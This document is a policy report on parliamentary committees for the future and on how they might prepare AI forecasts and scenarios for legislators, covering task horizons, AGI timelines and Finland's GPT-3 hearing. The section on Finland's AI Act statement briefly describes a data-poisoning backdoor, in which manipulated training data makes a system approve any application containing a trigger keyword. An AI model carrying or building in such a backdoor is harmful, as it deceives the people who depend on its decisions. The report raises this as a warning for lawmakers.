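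Between reports, the committee can send statements to other committees. It wrote 82 from 2000 to 2018, a little over four a year, while the average Finnish committee wrote nearly 20 a year around 2013. Only one of the 82 concerned legislation. The rest dealt with government reports, assessments and the budget, which the committee may comment on but does not decide. Some of Koskimaa and Raunio's interviewees called the statements a time-consuming formality. The committee's output rose to seven statements a year in 2016–2018, when it was trying to get closer to parliament's daily work.

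Most of the committee's effort goes into projects that its members choose themselves. At the start of a term, they usually spend more than six months hearing experts and discussing topics before agreeing on a plan. Small groups of members then lead the projects, and outside experts often write the longer studies. The committee issued 76 publications between 2000 and 2018, more than a third of them well over 100 pages long. A recent example, *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026), examines one hundred technologies that could bring radical change by 2045.

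In return for this free choice of subject, the members give up a guaranteed audience. In its 2013 entry on the committee, EPTA points out that Finland's Audit Committee may draft reports on subjects of its own choosing for the plenary to consider, a right the Committee for the Future lacked. It could only ask for a topical debate on its studies. Nobody has to respond to the committee's technology studies, although the government has to answer the resolutions in parliament's reply.

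### Who sits on it, and how much time they have

The parties share the 17 seats in proportion to their strength in parliament, and members normally serve on at least one other committee. Arter surveyed them in January 2000, and about 70% replied. Respondents spent an average of 6.3 hours a week on the committee's business, although a quarter spent ten or more. One member spent four hours a week on it and ten on his education committee. No respondent thought that other members of parliament regarded the committee as high in status, yet two-thirds had sought a seat on it.

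Dual membership lets members apply what they learn to their work on committees that write laws, but it also means that work on the future often comes second. Attendance in 2026 suggests that this is still a problem. A Finnish committee needs two-thirds of its members for a quorum, or 12 in this case. Only eight answered the roll call on 13 February, according to the minutes in Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 3/2026 vp* (2026), although others came later. Five answered it on 18 February, as Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 4/2026 vp* (2026) shows. The Eduskunta's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 19/2026 vp* (2026) lists ten even for the meeting at which the committee took up its draft reply to the government.

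A party has little reason to make its members attend when no bill depends on their votes. A parliament that copies the Finnish mandate should therefore expect poor attendance too, and might do better with fewer seats for members who really want them. Three meetings are a small sample, though, and attendance at other committees may be just as poor. A meeting can also go on without a quorum, and the one on 18 February lasted almost two hours.

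### How five other parliaments organised theirs

Later committees differ from Finland's in size, legal status and how they reach the public. The five descriptions below come mainly from *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*, which used interviews from 2021 and 2022.

| Country | Committee | Members | Status | Regular work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Committee for the Future (1993) | 17 | Permanent since 2000 | Reply to the Government Report on the Future each term |
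| Chile | Committee on Challenges of the Future, Science, Technology and Innovation (2012) | 5 senators | In place since 2012 | Congreso Futuro every year |
| Uruguay | Special Committee for the Future (2021) | 15, from a joint assembly of both chambers | Special committee | Report on the Future every September |
| Lithuania | Committee for the Future (2020) | 19 | Has its remit in parliament's statute | Long-term strategy, Lithuania 2050 |
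| Iceland | Future Committee (2018; in parliament since 2021) | 11 | Until the end of the electoral term | Opinions when other committees ask |
| Philippines | Committee on Sustainable Development Goals, Innovation and Futures Thinking (2019) | 15 senators | Temporary | Work with researchers and international organisations |

Aceituno counted all five of the newer committees as active in mid-2025. Finland's was at work in 2026 under its original name. The Icelandic and Philippine committees began with temporary mandates, so before visiting or copying them it is worth asking each parliament whether its committee still sits and what it is now called.

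Chile's committee relies on public attention more than Finland's does. Together with the government and the Chilean Academy of Sciences, it organises Congreso Futuro, an annual congress on science and the future. The congress gives scientists and ministers a shared interest in keeping the committee going, which is useful because Chile's foresight network is narrower than Finland's. However popular the congress is, it does not oblige the government to act. The committee has studied the lithium industry, space policy and neurotechnology, and it was behind the creation of a science ministry in 2018. Its five members can probably agree quickly, but they cannot represent many parties.

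Uruguay's parliament writes the report on the future. The report goes before both chambers on the last Monday in September, which is the Day of the Future by law. Legislators therefore control the subject and the timing, which Finnish legislators have to negotiate with the prime minister. But the Finnish government has to take a position because it writes the report, while Uruguay's procedure as described doesn't require the government to take one.

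Uruguay's committee also meets every month with a permanent advisory group that includes universities and think tanks. Regular meetings let experts follow a subject over time, while a witness at a hearing usually speaks only once. In *Discurso del Presidente de la Camara de Representantes de Uruguay*, his speech to the IPU's 152nd Assembly as Speaker of the lower house, Rodrigo Goni names collaboration with the private sector and universities as a main feature of these committees. Such collaboration brings in knowledge that a small parliament lacks, but it also creates a need for a rule that advisers declare their interests, especially when the committee studies a technology that some of them sell.

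Lithuania gave its committee a more active part in government planning. The committee can submit conclusions and proposals to parliament on any policy field, and its statute requires it to consider several subjects, including technological progress, migration and the modernisation of the state. It also worked with the government on the Lithuania 2050 strategy. Such cooperation lets members influence the text before it is final, but they will find it harder to criticise a strategy they helped to write. Finland's committee, which comments on a finished government report, can more easily point out what the ministries missed.

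Iceland's committee began outside parliament. In 2018 the prime minister appointed 11 members of parliament to a committee in her own office, because placing it in the legislature would have required a change in the law. The members enjoyed the informal way of working, and the committee moved to parliament after the 2021 election. The posts of chair and vice-chair alternate each year between government and opposition parties. This prevents either side from treating the committee as its own, but gives each chair only a year to lead work on questions that span decades. Finland distributes committee chairs among the parties according to their seats, and chairs often serve for a long time. In early 2026 the chair, Anna Kontula of the Left Alliance, and the vice-chair, Timo Harakka of the Social Democrats, both came from the opposition.

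The Philippine Senate added futures thinking to a committee on the UN's sustainable development goals. This gave the committee a ready-made agenda and obvious international partners, but the goals have a 2030 deadline, after which the committee will need a new purpose.

### Six decisions for the founders

1. Permanent or temporary? A temporary committee is easier to get past sceptics, who can judge its work before committing themselves. The Finnish committee won permanent status this way, but it lost most of a year after the 1995 election and had trouble organising meetings. Permanent status is also weaker than it sounds, because a change to the standing orders would be enough to abolish the Finnish committee. Starting with a temporary committee and fixing a date for a vote on making it permanent seems a sensible compromise.

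2. One chamber or both? A committee in one chamber is simpler to set up, but members of the other have little reason to defend it or use its work. A joint committee like Uruguay's reaches both. Where the chambers are very unequal, the choice matters more. Austria's future committee sits in the much weaker upper house, where it is unlikely to disturb anyone. Finland, Lithuania and Iceland have only one chamber and avoid the problem.

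3. Must the government reply? This is probably the most valuable right a committee can have. Founders should seek it for the committee's own studies as well as for replies to government reports, with a deadline. The cost is that ministers will then care about the wording, and parties may start telling their members how to vote. Limiting the right to one or two reports a year would keep most of the committee's work free of that pressure.

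4. How much staff of its own? The Finnish committee's small staff, which includes a permanent science adviser, is about the same size as that of several ordinary committees. Staff stay when members lose their seats, so they preserve knowledge of earlier projects. They also draw up the first list of witnesses, which gives them real influence over what members hear. Four people cannot write several book-length studies a year, and a committee of this size will depend on outside authors.

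5. Public or closed meetings? Finnish committees held more than 10,000 meetings between 2008 and 2014, of which 44 were public. The Committee for the Future organised 15 of these. Closed meetings let members think aloud and change their minds without seeing it in the newspapers. They do little to build public interest, however, and a committee without legislative power needs some. Open hearings followed by closed drafting would serve both purposes, and seminars and online consultations can reach people who would never attend a hearing.

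6. What link to the committees that legislate? During the 1999 debate, one Finnish member complained that other committees had not benefited from the committee's knowledge, because nothing obliged them to consult it. Compulsory opinions on bills would change that, but they could also turn it into another ordinary committee, which Finland's has tried to avoid. Joint steering groups are a better option. For its early technology studies, the Finnish committee set up groups of six to eight members and drew about half from other committees. A study of gene technology in food production involved members from the committees for agriculture, the environment and the economy, who could later use the results in their own work.

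The third and sixth decisions deserve the most effort in negotiations. A committee can add staff or open more meetings later, but once the other committees and the government are used to ignoring it, they have no reason to give it new rights.

### How these committees usually fail

Many of these bodies depend on one enthusiastic member, who may lose an election or become a minister. In the Philippines, Senator Pia Cayetano chaired the committee and drove much of its work through her own futures initiative. Finland's committee survived Paloheimo's departure because Tiuri came from another party, had his own reasons for wanting the committee and was ready to take over. Paloheimo had wanted it to concentrate on the environment, while Tiuri wanted it to concentrate on technology. A founder who recruits such an ally early gives up some control over the agenda but makes the committee much more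 likely to continue after both have left.

Fear among members of existing committees can stop a parliament from creating a new one, as it did twice in the German Bundestag. Since 2004 the Bundestag has instead appointed a 17-member Parliamentary Advisory Council on Sustainable Development. The council gives long-term questions a place in parliament, but it has a narrower remit than a full committee on the future would have had.

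The same fear arose in Finland. During the debate on permanent status, one member was astonished that colleagues seemed to regard the committee as a vote of no confidence in their own committees. Others complained that it had taken over the future as a subject. The founders had tried to prevent this by building its work around government reports, which no other committee could claim, and by leaving bills and the budget alone. These limits made the committee acceptable and probably helped it last, but they meant giving up direct influence. A parliament with nervous committee chairs could write the same limits into the new committee's mandate and let the chairs help choose some of its projects.

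The most common failure is that a committee publishes a good report and nothing happens. Interviewees in Finland told Koskimaa and Raunio that few members had time to read the long studies and that the studies were hard to connect with other parliamentary business. Even very good reports sometimes had no effect, or took years to have one.

Better publicity would help a little. Koskimaa and Raunio also suggest that the plenary adopt a short list of future topics at the start of a term or session and have working groups report back on them. Members who had voted for a topic might be more curious about the answer, although Koskimaa and Raunio doubt that many would invest the time. The committee can also change how it reports. A two-page summary with three specific questions for a named minister is harder to ignore than a long study addressed to society as a whole, especially if it arrives while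 the ministry is still drafting the relevant bill.

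## Preparing forecasts and scenarios about AI for legislators

When a minister is drafting a bill on AI, a committee for the future can find out which developments would matter most, how far experts disagree, and whether the bill would still work if the forecast considered most likely turned out to be wrong. It cannot tell the minister what AI systems will be able to do when the law takes effect.

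### From early signs to a tested bill

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the UK's Government Office for Science, explains the usual methods step by step. It advises starting with a question wide enough to allow for surprises. An inquiry into the future of the car, for example, will probably miss changes that an inquiry into the future of mobility would catch. Similarly, a committee that asks about chatbots in schools may overlook the possibility that children will do most of their learning elsewhere.

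Horizon scanning usually comes next. The office suggests recruiting up to ten people, who each write a page a week about a new development, how it relates to the question and why it could matter. After six weeks the committee has about 60 pages. In a half-day workshop, the group sorts the developments by likelihood and impact and picks four to eight for a report. A committee with as few staff as Finland's would need to borrow people from the parliament's research service or from universities to do the scanning.

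Horizon scanning gives members a list of developments to watch. It misleads when the people doing it all read the same sources. This happens easily with AI because developers publicise new models, while a hospital that stops using one seldom announces it. A simple check is to count how many of the scan's pages are about technology and how many are about law, work or society.

The Delphi method gathers expert opinion through several rounds of questionnaires. The answers are anonymous, so a junior researcher can contradict a famous one. First, each of 12 to 16 experts suggests about ten issues. The organisers merge similar answers and send back the list, from which each expert picks the ten most important. The experts then score the most popular issues, roughly the top 40%, for importance and perhaps urgency.

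The result is a ranked list of issues and a record of where experts disagree. The disagreement is often more useful to a committee than the ranking, and averaging the forecasts can hide it. If half the panel expects a development in 2028 and the other half expects it in 2050, the average is 2039, which nobody predicted. Experts may also agree only because the organisers invited people who think alike.

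To build scenarios, a group combines the developments that are both important and uncertain into two independent scales. For AI, one scale could run from slow to rapid progress and the other from a few dominant developers to many small ones. Crossing the scales gives four possible worlds, and the group spends four or five hours describing what work, education and politics would be like in each. People from outside parliament can take part. Uruguay's committee, for example, designs its scenarios in dialogue with different groups in society, according to UNDP's *Anticipatory Governance in the Legislative*.

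Scenarios let members rehearse decisions they have not yet had to make. Their main weakness is that a detailed story feels more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. Scenarios built on two scales also leave out a great deal, and scenarios alone do not give members the estimates of likelihood that the Finnish committee's experts wanted.

Backcasting means working back from a goal to the steps needed now. *Bridging Time Horizons*, Erokhin's presentation on scenario-building for parliaments, suggests marking elections and budgets on the timeline as the points when members can act. Its example sets a goal for Austria's birth rate of about 1.7 to 1.8 children per woman by 2040. To get there, childcare coverage would have to grow by at least 40% by the early 2030s, and about half of fathers would have to take parental leave. Parliament would need to raise child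 allowances and invest in childcare between 2025 and 2028, and review the results in 2028 and 2032.

This produces a list of steps with dates, which is much easier to debate than a vision of 2040. It works less well if members disagree about the goal or if other people control most of the steps. The Government Office for Science recommends sorting the steps by how much control the planners have over them. Many of the important steps would be outside the control of a small country with no leading AI developer, so the exercise would mainly show where that country needs allies.

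The last method is to test a bill against each scenario. Members split into one group per scenario, and each group decides whether the bill would be robust, redundant or in need of changes in that scenario. This takes about two hours and can reveal a weak clause while there is still time to rewrite it. A group that favours a bill may be tempted to adjust the scenario until the bill works, so the chair has to insist that each scenario stays as described. The office calls a single session "rough and ready", and a complicated bill may need several.

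### The timing problem

Most futures work looks a long way ahead. The Government Office for Science advises setting scenarios at least five years in the future, and generally ten to twenty. Its *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025) uses a definition of horizon scanning that covers threats and opportunities "beyond the Parliamentary term". In 2022 the Parliament of Finland's Committee for the Future called the perspective of 2030 "rather short for futures thinking". Looking this far ahead helps members get away from current disputes.

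Some AI forecasts, however, concern events within a single electoral term. The statement from the Montevideo summit in September 2023 raised the possibility of AGI within five years. According to *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, an article by the Swedish news service Omni, Eli Lifland said in November 2026 that he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. Lifland is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Scenarios that begin in 2045 would not help a government decide how to respond to such a warning.

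A committee can test a bill against ready-made scenarios in one day. Erokhin suggests quarterly sessions for members and briefs of one or two pages. A Delphi exercise takes longer, ideally three to six months, and its first answers may be out of date by the end. A committee would probably do better to keep a standing panel and ask it the same few questions every quarter, so that members can see whether the panel's opinions are changing.

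Long-range scenarios remain useful because several respected forecasts still put AGI around the middle of the century. A committee that worked only on the next two years would duplicate the work of ministries and be badly prepared if progress were slow.

### What a committee can learn from task horizons

Suppose a committee begins an 18-month inquiry into AI and office work, and a witness shows members a steep graph of task horizons. A task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on a set of tasks, has the AI attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. A 50% horizon of 16 hours means that the system has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 16 hours, not that it works alone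 for that long.

The committee wants to know how long the horizon will be when it reports. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A more recent estimate is four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). To project the horizon, multiply the starting value by two once for every doubling. This is arithmetic and assumes that the trend continues:

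- Doubling every 4 months: 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 doublings, and 16 × 2^4.5 ≈ 360 hours, or nine 40-hour weeks.
- Doubling every 7 months: 18 ÷ 7 ≈ 2.6 doublings, and 16 × 2^2.6 ≈ 95 hours, or a little over two weeks.

A difference of three months in the doubling time makes the answer nearly four times as large.

Both answers are also far beyond what METR could measure when it gave the 16-hour figure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, according to METR's January 2026 announcement.

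Even the starting value is uncertain. METR's March 2026 analysis suggests that correcting for errors in the human timings could cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any cut from zero to 60%. With a 60% cut, the horizon would be 6.4 hours at the start of the inquiry and about 145 or 38 hours at the end (own calculation). Estimates for the end of the inquiry therefore range from roughly 40 to 360 hours, even assuming the trend continues.

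METR has since added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on a report in The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 40-hour horizon would grow to 1,280 hours, or 32 working weeks, in 18 months. A committee that had used the older figures would have had to redo its calculation partway through its inquiry.

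Members may conclude from this that AI systems will probably be able to complete considerably longer software tasks by the time the committee reports. They should therefore put a date on any evidence about what AI cannot do, and avoid recommendations that depend on its present limits.

A projected time horizon of 360 hours does not mean that AI will be able to do nine weeks of work in any office job. METR's original tasks were mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a computer can check. The people METR timed knew little about the background to each task, much like new employees. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. A METR note of January 2026 gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to read and operate a computer screen. If that gap persisted, the 360 hours would shrink to about four to nine hours for such tasks.

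A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to reliability. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could delegate a lot of work to such a system after learning which tasks it can do, but delegating half of everything would be a mistake.

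### Why the 2026 forecasts differ

Members will eventually hear both that experts expect AGI in two years and that they expect it in 25. Much of this spread comes from three groups of forecasters. The AI Futures Project builds detailed models of how AI could speed up its own development. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of that project, estimates that task horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, and published its results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

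| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, AI Futures Project (November 2026) | Humanity loses control of its future | Very worried that it could happen within 3 to 12 months |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (2026) | AGI on a demanding definition | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
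| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (April–May 2026) | AGI on a demanding definition | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. Metaculus's two dates are more than four years apart, even though both were taken from the site on the same day. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could transform software development and still not meet that definition if it couldn't negotiate well enough.

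Lifland was also expressing a worry, not giving a median forecast. Someone can reasonably be very worried about an event with a 10% chance of happening, so a committee should ask him for a probability before comparing him with anyone else. The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which its median expert thought 80% likely. Someone who shared that view and whose median date, given that assumption, was 2050 would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so their unconditional median would be after 2050.

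The institute surveyed its experts in April and May, before METR's findings about faster progress at Anthropic in November. Some of the experts may have changed their minds since then.

But forecasters would still disagree even if they all used the same definition on the same day. They disagree mainly about whether AI that is good at checkable tasks will soon become good at choosing research directions, judging results and dealing with people. If it does, it can speed up its own development, and extrapolating from task horizons makes sense. If it gains those skills slowly, the lack of them will hold back everything else. In METR's November tests, AI systems designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results favour the view that these skills will come slowly, at least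 for now, although they do not show how long the weakness will last.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

Forecasters have recently made mistakes in both directions. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that even specialists were surprised in 2026. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, but METR estimated a factor of about two for Anthropic. Mowshowitz considers this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

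The writer Ramez Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that *AI 2027* and extrapolations from METR's graph greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. His evidence includes OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in which the company estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By METR's figures, the best models can do tasks that take a person a working week, but OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks.

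Mowshowitz and Naam can both be right, because they compare the same scenario with different evidence. AI has improved faster on tests than many experts expected, but it has been less useful at work than the tests implied. However, a success rate that doubles in seven months hardly suggests stagnation, which weakens Naam's case, and a committee that relied on the March figure in October would have been badly wrong. The most useful lesson for members is to ask every forecaster which measure they are predicting and how it relates to the decision the committee faces.

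Scenarios are much harder to score. The Government Office for Science says that some elements of a scenario will happen and others will not, and that it is hard to prove afterwards that futures work led to a better decision. Individual successes are easy to find, but one good prediction picked out years later is weak evidence of the method's usual accuracy. One such prediction came from the futurist Risto Linturi at the Finnish summit in October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. He showed parliamentarians a speech written by AI and delivered by a realistic artificial speaker, and told them that people would soon hold video conversations with AI and use it as a personal assistant.

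A committee can improve on this record with little effort. At each hearing, it could ask witnesses for probabilities on a few questions with clear answers and dates, and record their responses. Some witnesses would refuse, which members might also find informative. At the end of the term, the committee could publish scores for the accuracy of the forecasts, so that the next committee would know whose judgement deserved more weight.

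### Who supplies the evidence

The companies that develop advanced AI hold the best evidence about it. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with access to internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain.

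In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of it. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, but the redactions also protect the company's commercial interests. METR secured the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

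Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A developer in that position gains if investors believe its technology is advancing quickly and if legislators believe the company is careful. Members should ask its witnesses for measurements rather than impressions, without assuming that they are lying. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

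Independent witnesses have interests too. Evaluators need developers' permission to see internal data, which may make them reluctant to offend those developers. The reputations of critics and forecasters depend on their earlier predictions. A committee can address this by inviting people who are likely to disagree with each other and asking each what evidence would change their mind.

A committee could also ask to see redacted evidence in private. After METR's report, some people called for at least the US Congress to receive the full version. But members could not quote what they learned in a closed hearing, outside experts could not correct their misunderstandings, and the developer would choose what to show. A better first step is to ask developers to publish figures regularly in a fixed format. OpenAI says that AI companies should have to publish indicators of how much AI is speeding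 up AI development, so it would find it hard to object.

### Three scenarios and a bill

The forecasts can supply three scenarios, each with a sign that members could check. The thresholds for these signs are only illustrations, and a committee should choose and record its own before anyone knows which party the results will hurt.

1. Rapid progress. AI takes over most AI research within the current term, and systems change substantially between a bill's first reading and its entry into force. This is close to what the AI Futures Project fears. The sign would be that METR's staff judge at least a quarter of AI-designed evaluations useful, compared with none in November 2026.

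2. Uneven progress. By around 2030, AI does weeks of coding and other checkable work, but people still have to set goals and judge the results. This fits the period between Metaculus's two dates. The sign would be that task horizons keep doubling at least every seven months while OpenAI's agents still fail at most of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks at the end of 2027.

3. Slow progress. AI remains an assistant in most professions until the middle of the century, as the Forecasting Research Institute's medians suggest. The sign would be two METR updates in a row with a doubling time of more than a year.

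The evidence from late 2026 best fits uneven progress, since AI is handling longer tasks but failing tests of judgement. The acceleration at Anthropic is a reason to also take rapid progress seriously. Members who want probabilities can ask each witness to divide 100% among the three scenarios and a fourth possibility, that none of the three is right.

A bill might let AI decide claims for disability benefit, require an official to review every decision, and require an evaluation of the law after five years. If AI progress is slow, the bill works as written. If progress is uneven, the official supplies the judgement that the system lacks, so the main safeguard still works, but five years is a long time to wait for an evaluation. If progress is rapid, the bill needs changes, because officials may no longer be able to follow the system's reasoning and may start approving whatever it recommends.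 The government could also replace the system several times before anyone evaluates the law.

Two amendments would help. One would require the first evaluation after one year, and the other would let the benefits agency suspend the system immediately if errors increase. ParlAmericas' *Future perspectives on parliamentary work*, a briefing for legislators in the Americas, recommends review clauses to keep laws flexible. A law could also impose duties that take effect when the warning signs appear. If progress were slow, the amendments would result only in one early evaluation and an unused power, so members who disagree completely about AGI could still vote for them.

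## What existing bodies have done about AI

Finland's Committee for the Future has the fullest published record on AI of any committee of its kind. It has followed radical new technologies systematically since 2013, and in 2018 it commissioned a study of the social tensions they could cause. That year it also commented on the European Commission's communication *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, and its comments covered the power of algorithms. Chile's committee went further in one field, brain data, where its work led to legislation. Elsewhere the record is mostly single events, such as a seminar in Iceland.

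### Finland's hearing with GPT-3

In early 2021 the Finnish committee commented on a government report on foreign and security policy. It warned that interactive AI such as GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI, could hold millions of conversations at once, for instance on social media, and that people would find it harder to tell when they were talking to a machine. That April, members questioned GPT-3 themselves.

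Experts working for the committee had prepared two characters, Muskie and Saara. An expert explained in a written statement for the Eduskunta (2021) that the characters ran on GPT-3 through Project December, a service that gives the model a personality. According to the Eduskunta's *Committee for the Future heard AI probably as the first parliamentary committee* (2021), members first asked questions aloud and then moved to a chat, with the experts typing on a shared screen. The members discussed the answers and asked follow-up questions. Most questions were about the UN's 2030 Agenda for sustainable development, on which the committee was preparing a report, so the conversation covered poverty, unemployment and education.

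The committee was more interested in how the model handled difficult questions than in whether its answers were good. It also wondered whether AI could supply arguments and counterarguments as human experts do. In a later statement for the Eduskunta (2021), an expert said the most important result was that GPT-3 could answer like an environmental activist or like a captain of industry, depending on how the user steered it. A model that argues either side on request is not much help to a committee that wants a considered opinion, but it is very useful to someone who wants to run thousands of fake accounts with different politics.

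A blind test in which members had to tell GPT-3 from a person would have been a better way to study the danger the committee had described earlier that year. Questions about poverty mainly showed that the model could write fluently.

The committee followed up in its *Statement of the Committee TuVL 3/2021 vp* (Committee for the Future, 2021), on the EU's strategic foresight, which passed on five uses of AI suggested by experts. AI could search patent databases for early signs of change, group related observations, condense many possible futures into a few scenarios, monitor the signs that a scenario was coming true, and suggest unusual combinations of ideas that people would overlook. The committee proposed an EU programme to develop such methods. However, it ended by agreeing with the government's position while stressing its own points, so ministers had little they were obliged to answer.

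From April to December 2021 the committee also ran a project on conversational AI. It covered deepfakes and programs that pose as people on social media, according to EPTA's *The status and uses of discursive AI*. The next year the committee published a book by 20 experts, *Tekoälyratkaisut tänään ja tulevaisuudessa* ("AI solutions today and in the future"; Ailisto, Myllymäki and colleagues, 2022). The appendices reproduce the conversations with the two characters word for word, so readers can judge GPT-3's performance, according to the summary in EPTA's *AI solutions now and in the future*.

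Koskimaa and Raunio mention the hearing in *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* and consider the committee's political impact mostly indirect. We can probably claim no more than an indirect effect for the hearing too. It was cheap, and it let some members of parliament use a conversational AI system a year and a half before ChatGPT's release.

### Advice on the EU's AI Act

Later in 2021 the committee examined the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act. The proposal sorted AI systems by purpose into four groups, from prohibited uses to uses with little or no risk, so the same technology could be legal for one purpose and illegal for another.

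The committee heard three people in person: the futurist Risto Linturi, the secretary general of the Technology Advisory Board and a director from the technology industry's association. Nineteen researchers from universities and VTT, a state-owned research centre, sent written statements. One expert warned that experts needed to be chosen with special care because so much money depended on the rules. The individual experts included an industry representative, but nobody from a trade union or a civil rights organisation.

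The resulting statement, *Valiokunnan lausunto TuVL 9/2021 vp* (Tulevaisuusvaliokunta, 2021), contains several warnings specific enough to help someone drafting a law. For example, an attacker can manipulate a system's training data to build in a back door that is practically impossible to detect. A system that processes applications might then approve every application containing a certain harmless-looking keyword. Nobody can verify that a finished system works correctly in every situation, so the expert recommended checking how developers built it.

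Experts also explained why the proposed risk groups might not work. A company could use a system to publish train running times purely for information, which looks low-risk. A self-driving car might then rely on the same system to check that no train is coming at a level crossing, where an error could kill someone. The system's developer may not know that the car exists.

The committee's conclusions were more favorable to AI than these warnings might suggest. It wanted policy to start from the opportunities, and it called Europe's inability to produce technology giants a serious problem. It also urged particular caution in regulating something that nobody can define clearly, and compared AI with gene technology. An expert had told it that applied research based on gene transfer had made no progress in Finland and Europe for as long as the gene technology law had been in force. In the 2010s,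 authorities were still trying to apply definitions from the early 1990s to gene editing, which did not exist when legislators wrote the law.

This comparison is a good argument for laws that are easy to update but a weaker one for light regulation, because an outdated definition can also leave a dangerous technology outside the law.

The statement went to the Grand Committee, which handles EU affairs for the Finnish parliament. Its effect on the final Act would be very hard to trace, since Finland was one of 27 member states in the negotiations.

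### Finland after ChatGPT

Finland's parliament, the Eduskunta, held a topical debate on AI on 17 September 2024, almost two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of its members had signed a request for the debate. Harakka (2024), later the committee's vice-chair, told the plenary that the debate was overdue.

Finland needed national laws to supplement the EU's AI Act, and the government's bill reached parliament in May 2025. According to the Eduskunta's *PR 50/2025 rd* (2025), the Speaker's Council proposed sending the bill to the Commerce Committee and asking the committees for constitutional law, communications and culture for their opinions, but not the Committee for the Future.

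There was a reasonable case for leaving out the Committee for the Future, because other committees knew more about the questions the bill raised, such as which authorities would have which powers and how they could impose penalties. But the Committee for the Future had studied the same rules as a proposal and could have checked whether its experts' warnings still applied.

Besides studying robots and other new technologies, Finland's Committee for the Future (Tulevaisuusvaliokunta) took up AI in its 2026 hearings on the Government Report on the Future. The government had described four ways technological change could go by 2045, including a "techno-recession" and an age of technology dynasties. In the general round of hearings, experts told the committee that the government had not worked out how radical developments that are neither linear nor manageable would affect its scenarios or policy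 choices. This is a serious gap because some forecasters expect advanced AI to develop in that way. Parliament's reply makes only a vague demand on AI, which does little to fill this gap.

### Chile and the smaller records

Chile's Senate committee took up neurotechnology, meaning devices that record or influence brain activity. These devices need software, increasingly AI, to interpret the signals. Aceituno describes debates about "neurolaw", brain data and cognitive integrity, and reports that several emerging topics the committee took up have since entered legislation. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. Chile acted early, when few people owned a device that could reveal much about their thoughts. The constitutional principle still needs detailed laws and court decisions to give it effect, but few committees for the future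 can point to as much.

The Chilean committee could move from study to legislation because it also works on bills. According to the IPU, the committee made sure that the 2018 law creating the science ministry included a council to present long-term national strategies and a body to coordinate policy between ministries. In 2025 it was reviewing a bill to create an Agency for Strategic Futures, which would provide independent expertise on future opportunities and risks. Both measures could help Chile regulate AI competently, though neither regulates it.

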